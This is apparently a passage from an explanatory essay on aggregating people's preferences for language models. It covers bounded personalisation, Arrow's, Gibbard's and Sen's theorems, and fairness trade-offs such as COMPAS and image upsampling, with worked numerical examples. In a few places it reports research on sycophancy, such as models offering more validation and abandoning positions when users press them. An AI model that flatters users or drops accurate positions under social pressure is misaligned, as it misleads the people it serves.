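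People don't always prefer agreement, so a model that learned their preferences accurately wouldn't necessarily flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found in existing preference data that when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points. Participants in the five-country survey slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers think the difference is partly due to what each project asked people to do. A profile built from quick votes could therefore make the same person look keener on flattery than one built from more careful comparisons.

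A personal score also leaves out everyone except the user. A man who asks for a convincing message to trick a former partner into meeting him might be delighted with the result, and the answer would then get a perfect score because only his satisfaction counts.

### Personalising the manner but not the facts

Gârbacea's reply to these problems is "bounded personalization", which divides a model's behaviour into three categories:

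- Free to vary: style, tone, length, format, language and the level of expertise.
- Variable with safeguards: value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable users.
- The same for everyone: factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties.

This would leave much to personalise, since many disagreements between raters concern length, detail and tone. For topics that need safeguards, Gârbacea would let users inspect and correct their profiles, and the model would satisfy their preferences while exposing them to other views. Many people don't want to live in a filter bubble, and a model can learn that preference too. Gârbacea adds that uniform models carry the opposite risk, citing research in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

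Some evidence suggests that models can adapt their manner without giving up their judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with short descriptions of invented users. Given these descriptions, the models generally offered more emotional validation. They did not become systematically more likely to agree with errors on factual questions, and they challenged users' assumptions more often when giving personal advice. In debates, however, they became more open to the user's position. In a longer test, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent drew on personal experience than when the opponent used generic arguments.

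Manner and substance are also hard to separate. Suppose a patient who dislikes bad news asks about an operation with a 5% risk of serious complications. A model could state the risk in its first sentence or after three paragraphs of reassurance. Both answers contain the same facts, but they may leave the patient with different beliefs about the danger. A rule against changing facts would allow either answer, so developers also need a rule about emphasis.

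### Where aggregation returns

Personalisation removes the need to aggregate preferences when each person can have their own answer, the answer affects nobody else, and the model knows enough about the person. If one user wants a formal explanation of inflation and another wants a casual one, the model can give each of them the style they want.

The limits on personalisation can't themselves be fitted to each user. A rule that protects third parties from a user would be useless if that user could switch it off, so it has to apply to everyone, including people who disagree with it. People also disagree about what counts as a fact, which harms matter and how much exposure to other views is healthy. Many of the topics on which critics most often accuse models of bias also need safeguards.

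Suppose Groups 1 and 2 think that answer C harms other people and want to forbid it, while Group 3 thinks it is harmless. A majority vote would forbid C by 85% to 15%. Groups 1 and 2 would still get 1.0 each, but the best answer left for Group 3 is A, worth 0.2, and the average would fall to 0.88. A guaranteed minimum of 0.4 would keep C available to Group 3. To maximise average satisfaction, the developer would have to weigh Group 3's loss of 0.8 against the harm the others fear, which the table of values doesn't include.

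Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through "transparent deliberation" and procedures that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. Deliberation may bring people closer to agreement, but if they still disagree afterward, someone has to choose a rule for combining their views.

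## What theorems about combining rankings rule out

Even a personalised model needs some rules that apply to every user, and people disagree about those rules too. Economists and philosophers have long studied how to combine conflicting preferences, and their impossibility theorems show which conditions cannot all hold together. Avoiding the conflict means dropping or weakening at least one condition, and every such choice has a drawback.

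### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- Any opinions: whatever rankings people submit, the rule produces a consistent ranking. If it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it puts X above Z.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
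- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two, not on where they place anything else.
- No dictator: there is no person whose preferences the overall ranking always follows.

With two options, majority rule meets all four if it may declare ties. With three or more, no rule does.

The three-group example shows the main step of the proof. Group 1 ranks the answers ABC, Group 2 ranks them BCA and Group 3 ranks them CAB. Suppose a rule lets Groups 1 and 3 together put A above B. If the rule also puts A above C, it sides with Group 1 against the other two groups, which both prefer C to A. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so the rule sides with Group 3 against the other two groups, which both prefer B to C. Either way, one group alone now has the power that Groups 1 and 3 shared.

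A group has power over a pair of answers if one is ranked above the other whenever everyone in the group prefers it. Independence means that how people rank a third answer doesn't affect this result, and Arrow showed that a group with power over one pair has power over every pair. Under unanimity, the whole population has this power. Each time a group with this power is divided in two, one part keeps it, so repeated division eventually leaves one person with the power, the dictator.

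Familiar rules fail in different ways. Majority rule gives the ranking ABC in the example, but it produces a cycle if two people in every hundred move from Group 1 to Group 3. Borda scoring never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. It ranks B above A by 119 points to 117, but without C, A would win by 66 to 34.

### How much of the theorem applies to a trained model

Arrow's theorem applies to a reward model because the model turns comparisons into a ranking. The model usually violates Arrow's independence condition, so its ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses raters saw. The theorem constrains the policy less, because a policy can give different answers in different runs.

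A developer could pick a person at random and adopt that person's whole ranking. The chance that A ranks above B would then be 66%, wherever people place C. This method preserves unanimous preferences, and no particular person always gets their way. If the model outputs only the chosen person's favourite, the result still depends somewhat on C, though few people would call that a defect. Removing C would raise A's share of the output from 51% to 66%, because Group 3 prefers A to B.

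Numerical satisfaction scores can also avoid this problem, provided they mean the same thing for everyone. B's average score is 0.70 and A's is 0.54, whether or not C is available. But suppose the developer doesn't trust the common scale, and rescales each person's scores so that their worst available answer gets 0 and their best gets 1. B still wins when all three answers are available, but A wins by 0.66 to 0.34 without C, so the ranking of A and B again depends on whether C is available.

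*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) proves a related result that also holds when people express preferences as numbers without a common scale. No rule can satisfy unanimity, treat people equally, treat options equally, and give a result that doesn't depend on how anyone divides the population into blocks. The impossibility holds for three or more options if preferences are numerical, and for four or more if people submit rankings.

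Developers who train a reward model for each country and then combine them could end up favoring an option that most people rank lower. Suppose they divide the example population into three equal regions and let each region's majority count for everyone in it. The 34% who prefer B could make up 51% of the people in two of the regions. B would then beat A with two thirds of the weight, although 66% of people prefer A. Averaging satisfaction within each region and then weighting the regions by population avoids this, because the result equals the overall average, but it requires satisfaction values that are comparable between people.

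Arrow's theorem covers only rules that receive nothing but rankings, though writers sometimes apply it more broadly. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) concludes from the theorem that no debate between AI agents can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. But the agents in that study divide hospital resources using information about patients' needs and chances of survival, which is much richer than rankings.

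### Cycles and the detail a reward model can see

If the three groups were equally large, two thirds of people would prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the vote, and the log-odds of a two-thirds vote are log 2. Matching all three votes would therefore require

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08

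But each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is always zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Training on those scores would leave the starting model's mix of answers unchanged.

The sum can differ from zero without a majority cycle. With the original group sizes, it is about 2.36, even though A beats both other answers. If there is a cycle, any ranking must also reverse at least one majority.

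If every ranking were equally likely, a large population's majority preferences would form a cycle among three answers about 9% of the time, and the chance that no answer beats all the others would approach 100% as the number of answers grew. Real opinions have more structure. When they are single-peaked along a line, such as left to right, the median person's favourite beats or ties with every other answer. Where cycles occur, Nash learning can randomise among the answers in the cycle. A developer who knows which rater made which choice can also fit a separate reward model for each group, since each group's ranking contains no cycle.

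Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's fit to a cycle depends on which responses it can distinguish. In their example, the first response has one feature, the second has another, and the third has both. The votes form the two-thirds cycle. A reward model that detects only the first feature must give the first and third responses equal scores, so it predicts an even split between them, although the vote is two to one. A model that detects both features can give each response a different score, but no set of scores fits the cycle perfectly.

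Both models have the same total error, because the best either can do is predict 50% for every pair. The cruder model's error comes entirely from merging different responses, while the more detailed model's comes entirely from inconsistent votes.

In the experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings, judgements of chatbot conversations and artificial data, an intermediate level of detail often worked best, both for ordinary reward models and for DPO. This does not show that developers should prefer cruder reward models. A detailed representation that contains everything in a cruder one can reproduce the cruder one's scores, so with perfect fitting its total error can't be higher. Where the total error rose in such cases, the likely cause is imperfect fitting, for instance because the model had to learn more scores from the same comparisons. Extra detail can't reduce the error below the minimum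 set by the cycles.

### Majority against proportion

Some conflicts between definitions of "unbiased" can be shown without a deep theorem. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, a model can't satisfy both proportional representation, which requires it to give that answer 51% of the time, and majority representation, which requires it to give that answer 100% of the time.

The same conflict occurs unless everyone agrees, and it is worst with a bare majority. If the targets are 51% and 100%, a model that gives the first answer 75.5% of the time misses each by 24.5 points, and any other probability would miss one of them by more. The adjustable method of Kim and colleagues lets a developer choose a point between the two targets, but it doesn't satisfy both.

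A developer can keep both by applying majority rule to joint decisions and proportion to questions about what people think.

### Rules under which lying never pays

Any rule works on the preferences people report, so its guarantees mean less if people can gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule always chooses a single answer and has at least three possible results, people can sometimes gain by lying unless the rule is a dictatorship.

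Gibbard extended the analysis to random rules in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). Each person submits a ranking without ties, and the rule assigns a probability to every option. An honest ranking must give each person at least as much expected value as any lie, for every set of values that fits their true ranking. Gibbard proved that any such rule is a lottery over rules of two simple kinds. One kind depends on only one person's ranking, and the other can only produce one of two options fixed in advance.

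If the rule must also never choose an option when there is another that everyone prefers, then with three or more options only random dictatorship remains. Some people may have a higher chance of selection than others, unless the rule must also treat everyone alike.

Dropping the unanimity condition allows other rules under which nobody gains by lying. For example, a developer could pick a pair of answers and a person at random, then give whichever of the two that person prefers. Lying doesn't help, because the person's ranking is used only to choose between those two answers. In the three-group example, this gives 39% A, 40% B and 21% C, in proportion to their Borda scores. Ordinary training with λ = 1 gives nearly the same output, 40% A, 41% B and 19% C. The strong incentive to misreport under ordinary training therefore comes largely from a small λ, which lets an answer with a narrow lead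 in the scores dominate the output. But the lottery is wasteful, because even if everyone ranked A first, it would give another answer a third of the time. Random dictatorship avoids that waste, though it can never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

If opinions are single-peaked, a developer can instead choose the median person's favourite. Someone to the left of the median can't pull the result left by exaggerating, because they are already counted on that side. They could only push it right, away from what they want. Alternatively, the developer can accept that lying may bring a limited gain. That may be acceptable with paid raters, who usually don't know how others voted and have little stake in the result. It is riskier with public feedback, where a campaign could organise thousands of users.

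### Efficiency, honesty and a share for everyone

Gibbard's theorem assumes full rankings. A simpler question, such as which answers a person finds acceptable, might give better results. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*. Each person approves some options, the rule divides 100% among all the options, and a person's satisfaction is the total share that goes to options they approve. For a language model, the shares would be the probabilities of its answers.

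They consider three conditions:

- Efficiency: no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Strategyproofness: nobody can gain by misreporting which options they approve.
- Positive share: everyone gets more than zero.

Brandt's *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* shows that no rule meets all three conditions when there are at least four options and at least six people. Positive share protects minorities only very weakly, since one answer in a million would satisfy it.

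Any two of the conditions can hold together. Suppose people in the running example approve every answer they value at 0.5 or more. Group 1 then approves A and B, Group 2 approves B and C, and Group 3 approves only C.

| Rule | How it divides the output | Result | Condition it can violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Everything goes to the most widely approved answer | 100% B | Positive share |
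| Conditional utilitarian | Each person's equal portion goes to the most widely approved answer among those they approve | 85% B, 15% C | Efficiency |
| Nash product | The product of everyone's satisfaction is as large as possible | 77% B, 23% C | Strategyproofness |

The Nash product rule protects minorities because it maximizes the product of everyone's satisfaction, which is zero if any one person's satisfaction is zero. *Fair mixing* (2017) singles out this rule and the conditional utilitarian rule as especially desirable where protecting minorities matters most.

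Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) show in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that under the Nash product rule, a person can at most double their satisfaction by lying. The rule also guarantees that if a share s of the population all approve some common answer, that group's average satisfaction is at least s. No rule with this guarantee can limit the gain from lying to less than a factor of two.

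Maximin, which puts the worst-off first, does much worse. In one of their examples, two people approve only option a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. Maximin divides the output equally between a and c, so each person approves of half of it. If the person who approves b and c claims to approve only b, the rule gives each option a third, and that person actually approves of two thirds of the output. In the worst cases, the gain from lying grows in proportion to the number of options. A chatbot has a huge number of possible responses, so this is a serious weakness in a rule meant to protect minorities.

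In simulations, people could nearly always gain something by lying under the Nash product rule, but never much. The limit of two applies to one person acting alone, not to an organised group whose members all misreport together.

### When training overrides a unanimous preference

An unrestricted reward model satisfies unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Standard training can then violate unanimity. It can also violate majority consistency by missing the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce that ranking.

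Suppose the two features are detail and clarity. A majority of raters like both equally, while a minority dislike detail and don't care about clarity. Three responses have these features:

| Response | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

The majority rank the three responses first, second, third, and the minority rank them in reverse. The best-fitting scores are equally spaced because the vote splits the same way on every pair. The responses' levels of detail are also equally spaced, so the reward model puts all its weight on detail and none on clarity.

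Suppose each response also has a near-copy. The copy of the third response has slightly less detail than the original, but its gain in clarity is slightly larger than its loss of detail. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the reward model scores it lower because it has less detail. Changing the weights to correct this mistake would worsen the fit on the larger, disputed differences more than it would improve the fit on this tiny one.

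Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that unanimity is rare among many raters but common when the "voters" are a few written principles. For example, some developers have an AI judge compare responses by criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better than another by every criterion could still get a lower score. The paper proves that this can happen even with more flexible reward models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer.

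*Axioms* proposes a fix that replaces the training objective with a voting rule. The rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way. This satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, and requires only the majority preference on each pair and the pairs on which everyone agrees. The method ranks a fixed list of responses, so developers would have to adapt it for a model that can write any text.

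Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual objective and change the data. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features that separates the two responses) and a length (the size of the difference). If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters want different things, the best-fitting weighted sum matches every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared. If the lengths vary, it can fail to match a unanimous preference even when the coverage is even. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover the directions evenly.

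This repair restores only unanimity, so majority consistency can still fail under the same ideal conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. If two groups want different weights, majority consistency requires the reward model to switch completely from one group's weights to the other's when support passes 50%. They suggest that a blend would be better in many uses, a view that supporters of proportional representation would share but that supporters of majority rule have no reason to accept.

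### Representing every pairwise vote with a few rankings

Developers who want such a blend could use several reward models, each with its own ranking, and aim for pairwise proportionality. This means the k rankings reflect n people's head-to-head preferences in proportion to how many people hold each one.

In October 2026, Halpern and colleagues proved that for any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, there are n rankings that no k rankings can represent in this way. Representation is always possible outside that range, for instance by leaving out one person's ranking when n is k + 1.

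Their smallest case has four people, two representative rankings and 24 answers. A preference shared by all four people must appear in both rankings, and one shared by two or three people must appear in at least one of them. The researchers arranged the answers in four loops, in which unanimous preferences alternate with preferences that only two people share. No ranking can contain every preference in a loop. If one representative ranking contained none of a loop's two-person preferences, the other would have to contain them all, along with the unanimous ones, so each must contain at least one two-person preference from every loop. Further unanimous preferences link the loops so that any ranking that did this would contain a cycle, which is impossible.

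The result illustrates An and Du's general caution that classical guarantees usually cover the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed. An exhaustive search found no failures with four people, two representatives and up to seven answers. Halpern and colleagues expect failures to be uncommon when the numbers are small, but a chatbot has far more than seven possible answers to most questions.

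The problem disappears if opinions are single-peaked or single-crossing. Opinions are single-crossing if people can line up so that, for every pair of answers, everyone who prefers one answer stands to one side of everyone who prefers the other. Voters lined up from left-wing to right-wing might come close to this on economic questions. When opinions are single-crossing, the developer can even choose the representatives from people's actual rankings.

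Approximation is also possible, but the known guarantee is weak. If a preference is guaranteed a place only when it has twice the usual support, a developer can take any ranking, use it for half the representatives, and use its reverse for the other half. The representatives then split about evenly on every pair, which meets the relaxed condition without using anyone's opinion. A useful approximation would need a stricter condition.

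### Rights against unanimity

The theorems so far treat every preference as a legitimate claim on the result. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) adds individual rights, meaning that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. It proves that no rule can grant these rights while also working for any opinions and respecting unanimous preferences.

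Sen's example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the same conflict can arise with a chatbot. Suppose a company can let its model write explicit fiction only for a devout group, only for a permissive group, or for neither. The devout group would most like neither group to have the fiction. Its second choice is to have the fiction itself, because its members think it would do the permissive group more harm. The permissive group would most like the devout group to have the fiction, to broaden their minds. Its second choice is to have the fiction itself, and its last choice is for neither group to have it.

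Each group has the right to decide whether it receives the fiction when the other group doesn't. The devout group would rather neither group receive it, so their right rules out giving it only to them. The permissive group would rather receive it than have neither group receive it, so their right rules out withholding it from both. That leaves giving it only to the permissive group, but both groups would prefer giving it only to the devout group, so each of the three options violates either a right or a unanimous preference.

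The theorem shows that a minority's right can block an option that everyone prefers, including that minority, but it doesn't make minority rights impossible. One response is to let people waive their rights. The devout group could agree to receive the fiction so that the permissive group doesn't. But a small group may accept such a deal under pressure, and a rater who judges pairs of responses has no way to negotiate one.

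Another response is to restrict which preferences count. The conflict arises because each group cares about what the other receives. If the company counted only what people want for themselves, giving the fiction to the permissive group alone would suit everyone. Dworkin makes a similar argument against counting preferences about how other people should be treated. Developers would need different data to do this, because an ordinary comparison doesn't show whether a rater chose a response for personal use or because of what other people should see. They could ask raters about each separately.

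But ignoring every preference about other people's answers would go too far. A religious minority may object when a model expresses contempt for it in conversations with other users. If the company ignored that objection because it concerns other people's answers, it would need another reason to protect the minority, such as the harm that contempt does to its members.

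## Which groups count, and which kind of equality between them

A company that wants to protect a minority has to decide who belongs to it and what equal treatment would mean. Arrow's theorem and related theorems don't settle this, because they treat people as separate voters. Research on algorithmic fairness does compare groups, and it has also produced impossibility theorems. Most of these concern programs that sort people into categories, such as likely and unlikely to reoffend. A language model produces text, so the closest results are about programs that generate images.

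### Three definitions for programs that generate

PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs, once turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a clear picture of a white man. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ask what fairness would mean for a program that has to reconstruct an original it cannot see. They define three standards:

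- Equal accuracy, which they call representation demographic parity: members of every group have the same chance that the output shows someone from their own group.
- Proportional representation: each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the originals.
- Conditional proportional representation: the shares also match among all the originals that produce the same blurred image. If a third of the people behind one blurred image are women, the program shows a woman a third of the time.

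A program that tries to be right as often as possible can violate all three. Suppose 80% of the originals show dogs and 20% show cats, and a cat photo is never more than twice as likely as a dog photo to produce a given blurred image. Even the most cat-like blurred image has at least a two-thirds chance of showing a dog, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3. The most accurate program therefore always produces a dog.

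PULSE behaved much like this. In one test with 125 cats and 500 dogs, it turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats. With 500 cats and 125 dogs, it turned 1 of the cats into a dog and 123 of the dogs into cats.

### Equal accuracy against proportional output

Suppose a majority makes up 80% of a population and a minority 20%, and a program misrepresents 10% of each. The minority keeps 18% of the outputs and gains another 8% from misrepresented members of the majority, so its share is 26% instead of 20%. For any error rate e, the minority's share is

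0.2 × (1 − e) + 0.8 × e = 0.2 + 0.6e

This equals 0.2 only if e is zero, so only a perfectly accurate program satisfies both standards.

Jalal and colleagues prove that the same conflict occurs with any number of groups if one group makes up more than half the population and the program can't always tell its members from the rest. The conflict can be very small. In the three-group example, a program that is right for 90% of each group can give Group 1 at most 50.8% of the output, compared with its 51% share of the population. If Group 1 fell below half, the arithmetic would no longer rule out meeting both standards.

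A program can also be equally accurate for every group and still heavily overrepresent one of them in its output. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that is right half the time for every group, but whenever it misrepresents someone from another group, it turns them into a member of the first group. With ten equally large groups, the first makes up half of the output instead of a tenth. The researchers tested a range of real sharpening programs on faces and found none that was statistically fair.

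### From blurred images to unidentified users

A chatbot that tries to match each user's view in its answers has a similar problem if it doesn't know who is asking. The user's view corresponds to the original image, and the conversation to the blurred one.

Suppose 80% of users hold one view and 20% hold another. The only clue to a user's view is a phrase that two thirds of the minority and one third of the majority use. The model could give each user the view they are more likely to hold given the clue, which here is always the majority view. It could instead give the minority view to everyone who uses the phrase and the majority view to everyone else. Or it could use posterior sampling, which gives each view with a probability equal to its share among users with the same clue. Users of the phrase would then get the minority view a third of the time, because a third of them hold it, and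 other users would get it a ninth of the time.

| Rule | Minority users who get their own view | Majority users who get their own view | Minority view's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the likelier view | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Posterior sampling | 26% | 81% | 20% |
| Follow the clue | 67% | 67% | 40% |

The majority's view is more likely even among people who use the phrase, so a model that tries to match as many users as possible follows it. Posterior sampling is proportional, and following the clue is equally accurate for both groups. Posterior sampling would be the same as random dictatorship if there were no clue, and the same as personalisation if the clues were perfect.

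Real clues to a person's politics can be about this weak. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o could guess from online posts whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on one site and 0.62 on another when given a single text. Combining its most confident guesses about many of a person's non-political comments raised the score to 0.80 on Reddit. Newer models may do better, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more evidence, but some errors will remain.

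The image theorem does not cover everything a chatbot might do. A sharpening program must return one face, but a chatbot can ask users what they think or describe several views in one response. The conflict arises only when the model gives an answer that suits one view and leaves out the others. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer to recover, but some users have no settled view or would rather read something they disagree with. The groups here are people who share a view. Unlike a face, an answer doesn't have an ethnicity or an age, and people of the same ethnicity or age often disagree.

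Models that guess from demographic cues can therefore misjudge both who the user is and what the user thinks. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model given only a user's identity label can infer a political stance from a stereotype and shift towards it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models infer demographic traits from stereotypical cues, and that for some groups the inference persists after users say they belong to a different group. Correct posterior sampling would give a user's own statement far more weight than a stereotype.

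Developers could try to stop the guessing. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) removed the internal signal associated with a demographic cue. This often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether they could remove one cue's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the trait.

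### Groups and their subgroups

Equal accuracy also depends on how finely someone divides the population. Suppose a program shows 90% of South Asian people as South Asian, 90% of East Asian people as East Asian and 90% of white people as white. It shows another 4% of each Asian group as members of the other. The program is equally accurate for all three groups. But if South Asian and East Asian people count as one group, those 4% are no longer errors, and the program is 94% accurate for Asian people and 90% accurate for white people.

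Jalal and colleagues prove that equal accuracy can hold for both groupings only if the program never confuses the two subgroups. Since any two images could be put in different groups, only a perfectly accurate program can meet the standard for every possible grouping.

A chatbot with no information about its users has the same problem that even-handedness had when an editor split B into two variants. In the three-group example, it is equally accurate for all three groups only if it gives A, B and C a third of the time each, whatever the groups' sizes. If Group 2 divides into supporters of two versions of B, the chatbot must give each of the four answers a quarter of the time, and B's total rises from a third to half.

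Posterior sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't use groups. It picks each possible original with the probability that it produced the input, so any group of originals appears in the right proportion, even if someone defines the group later. This matters most for groups that nobody thought to list. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method achieves conditional proportional representation for every grouping.

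The drawback of posterior sampling is that, when there are two groups, the minority always has a higher error rate than the majority. This is because it changes as many minority members into majority members as the reverse. If a minority is 20% of the population and 40% of its members are misrepresented, that is 8% of the population. An equal number of majority members are misrepresented, but they are only 10% of the majority. In the test with 125 cats and 500 dogs, posterior sampling got 70 cats (56%) and 59 dogs (12%) wrong.

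Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention. A developer can restore equal accuracy by sampling as if the groups had different sizes, but then has to specify the groups. Posterior sampling also depends on accurate probabilities, and a language model learns how common views are from training text in which some people's opinions appear far more often than others'.

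A model can also match every group's share exactly and still reproduce one group much worse than the others, as Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove in *Equalized Generative Treatment*. They found such gaps in images of men and women and in Wikipedia-style biographies, even after correcting the shares. A chatbot could likewise express a minority's view 20% of the time but always as a caricature. They propose requiring similar quality for every group, and pursue this by training on whichever group the model reproduces worst, much as methods that protect the worst-off group do.

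### Components that classify

The best-known fairness theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend, and the figures on both sides were largely correct.

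Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that estimate the probability that a person is a "positive", such as someone who will reoffend. They set three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positives, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for positives: the average score of positives is the same in each group.
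- Balance for negatives: the average score of negatives is the same in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups contain the same proportion of positives or the scores predict perfectly. To see why, let p be a group's proportion of positives, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

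If prediction is imperfect, this rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the proportions are nearly equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positives, the miss rate is the share of positives that go unflagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that get flagged. They are related by the equation

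false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a filter blocks abusive messages with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for each of two groups of users. Half of the first group's messages are abusive, compared with a fifth of the second group's.

| Per 100 messages | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 50 | 20 |
| Abusive messages blocked | 40 | 16 |
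| Harmless messages blocked | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A harmless message from the first group is four times as likely to be blocked as one from the second. To lower the first group's rate to 5% without changing the precision, the filter would have to miss 80% of that group's abusive messages. Keeping the miss rate the same would instead require raising the precision to 94%, so a blocked message from the first group would be more likely to be abusive than one from the second. The proportions of abusive messages may also be unreliable. If raters wrongly mark one group's slang as abusive, the data will exaggerate how much abuse that group sends.

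The same calculation applies to a program that predicts whether each group will approve of a response. Suppose one group approves of half of all responses and another approves of a fifth. A program with the same precision and miss rate for both groups can wrongly predict approval for 20% of the responses the first group dislikes and 5% of those the second group dislikes. A developer who uses these predictions to select responses may overlook more of the first group's objections.

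These theorems do not apply to everything a chatbot writes. A filter's decision is right or wrong depending on whether the message was abusive, but an essay about gun laws doesn't classify anyone as positive or negative, so equal false positive rates have no meaning for it until someone defines what counts as a positive.

### Errors that cancel out

A model can match a population's overall preferences exactly while misrepresenting every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps the two probabilities. The overall probability is still 0.5, so an audit of that figure would find no error.

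A model can reverse two groups only if it can distinguish them. Otherwise, it would give A equally often to both, and if it matched the total, its rate would be 0.3 away from each group's. When the conversation reveals the user's group, conditional proportional representation rules out the reversal, because the model must match the people who would send that conversation.

An audit therefore needs to use the groups in which errors might cancel, and these may not be the obvious ones. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. An audit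 that looked only at politics and ethnicity would have missed the largest differences. Demographic groups may be irrelevant on other matters. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people tended to prefer responses with a less human-like tone, and that this preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

Dividing the population more finely reveals more errors but leaves fewer people in each group. A poll of 1,000 people can estimate an evenly divided opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but the margin grows to about 10 points for a subgroup of 100 and about 31 for a subgroup of 10. Wu and Bodhwani note that the average for an age group, for instance, can't replace the average for people in that age group who share a gender and religion, who may be far fewer.

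More data would not settle where to draw the boundaries between groups. Jalal and colleagues point out that a person and an observer may describe that person's race differently. Self-identified race predicts voting better, while observed race is more informative about discrimination. An audit of political views and an audit of insulting treatment might therefore need to classify the same people differently.

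The result of a bias test can also depend on how the test signals a user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared explicit descriptions, names and past conversations. The changes in a model's responses had a correlation of about 0.98 between black and white users when the type of cue was the same, but only about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. Two auditors testing the same groups could therefore reach different conclusions because one used names and the other used descriptions.

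### Whether any standard fits a general-purpose model

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further than the theorems about conflicting standards. They argue that developers cannot make a general-purpose language model meet even one demanding standard of group fairness, because each standard requires a defined population, use and set of groups. A court can check a risk score against the defendants in its own district, but a chatbot has no such fixed population. Its uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing such information from the model would make it worse at medicine, and the removal would be incomplete because text contains many indirect clues to gender.

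They add that a system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair. Suppose two filters each let through half of every group's messages. If they block the same half of Group 1's messages but opposite halves of Group 2's, half of Group 1's messages get through and none of Group 2's do.

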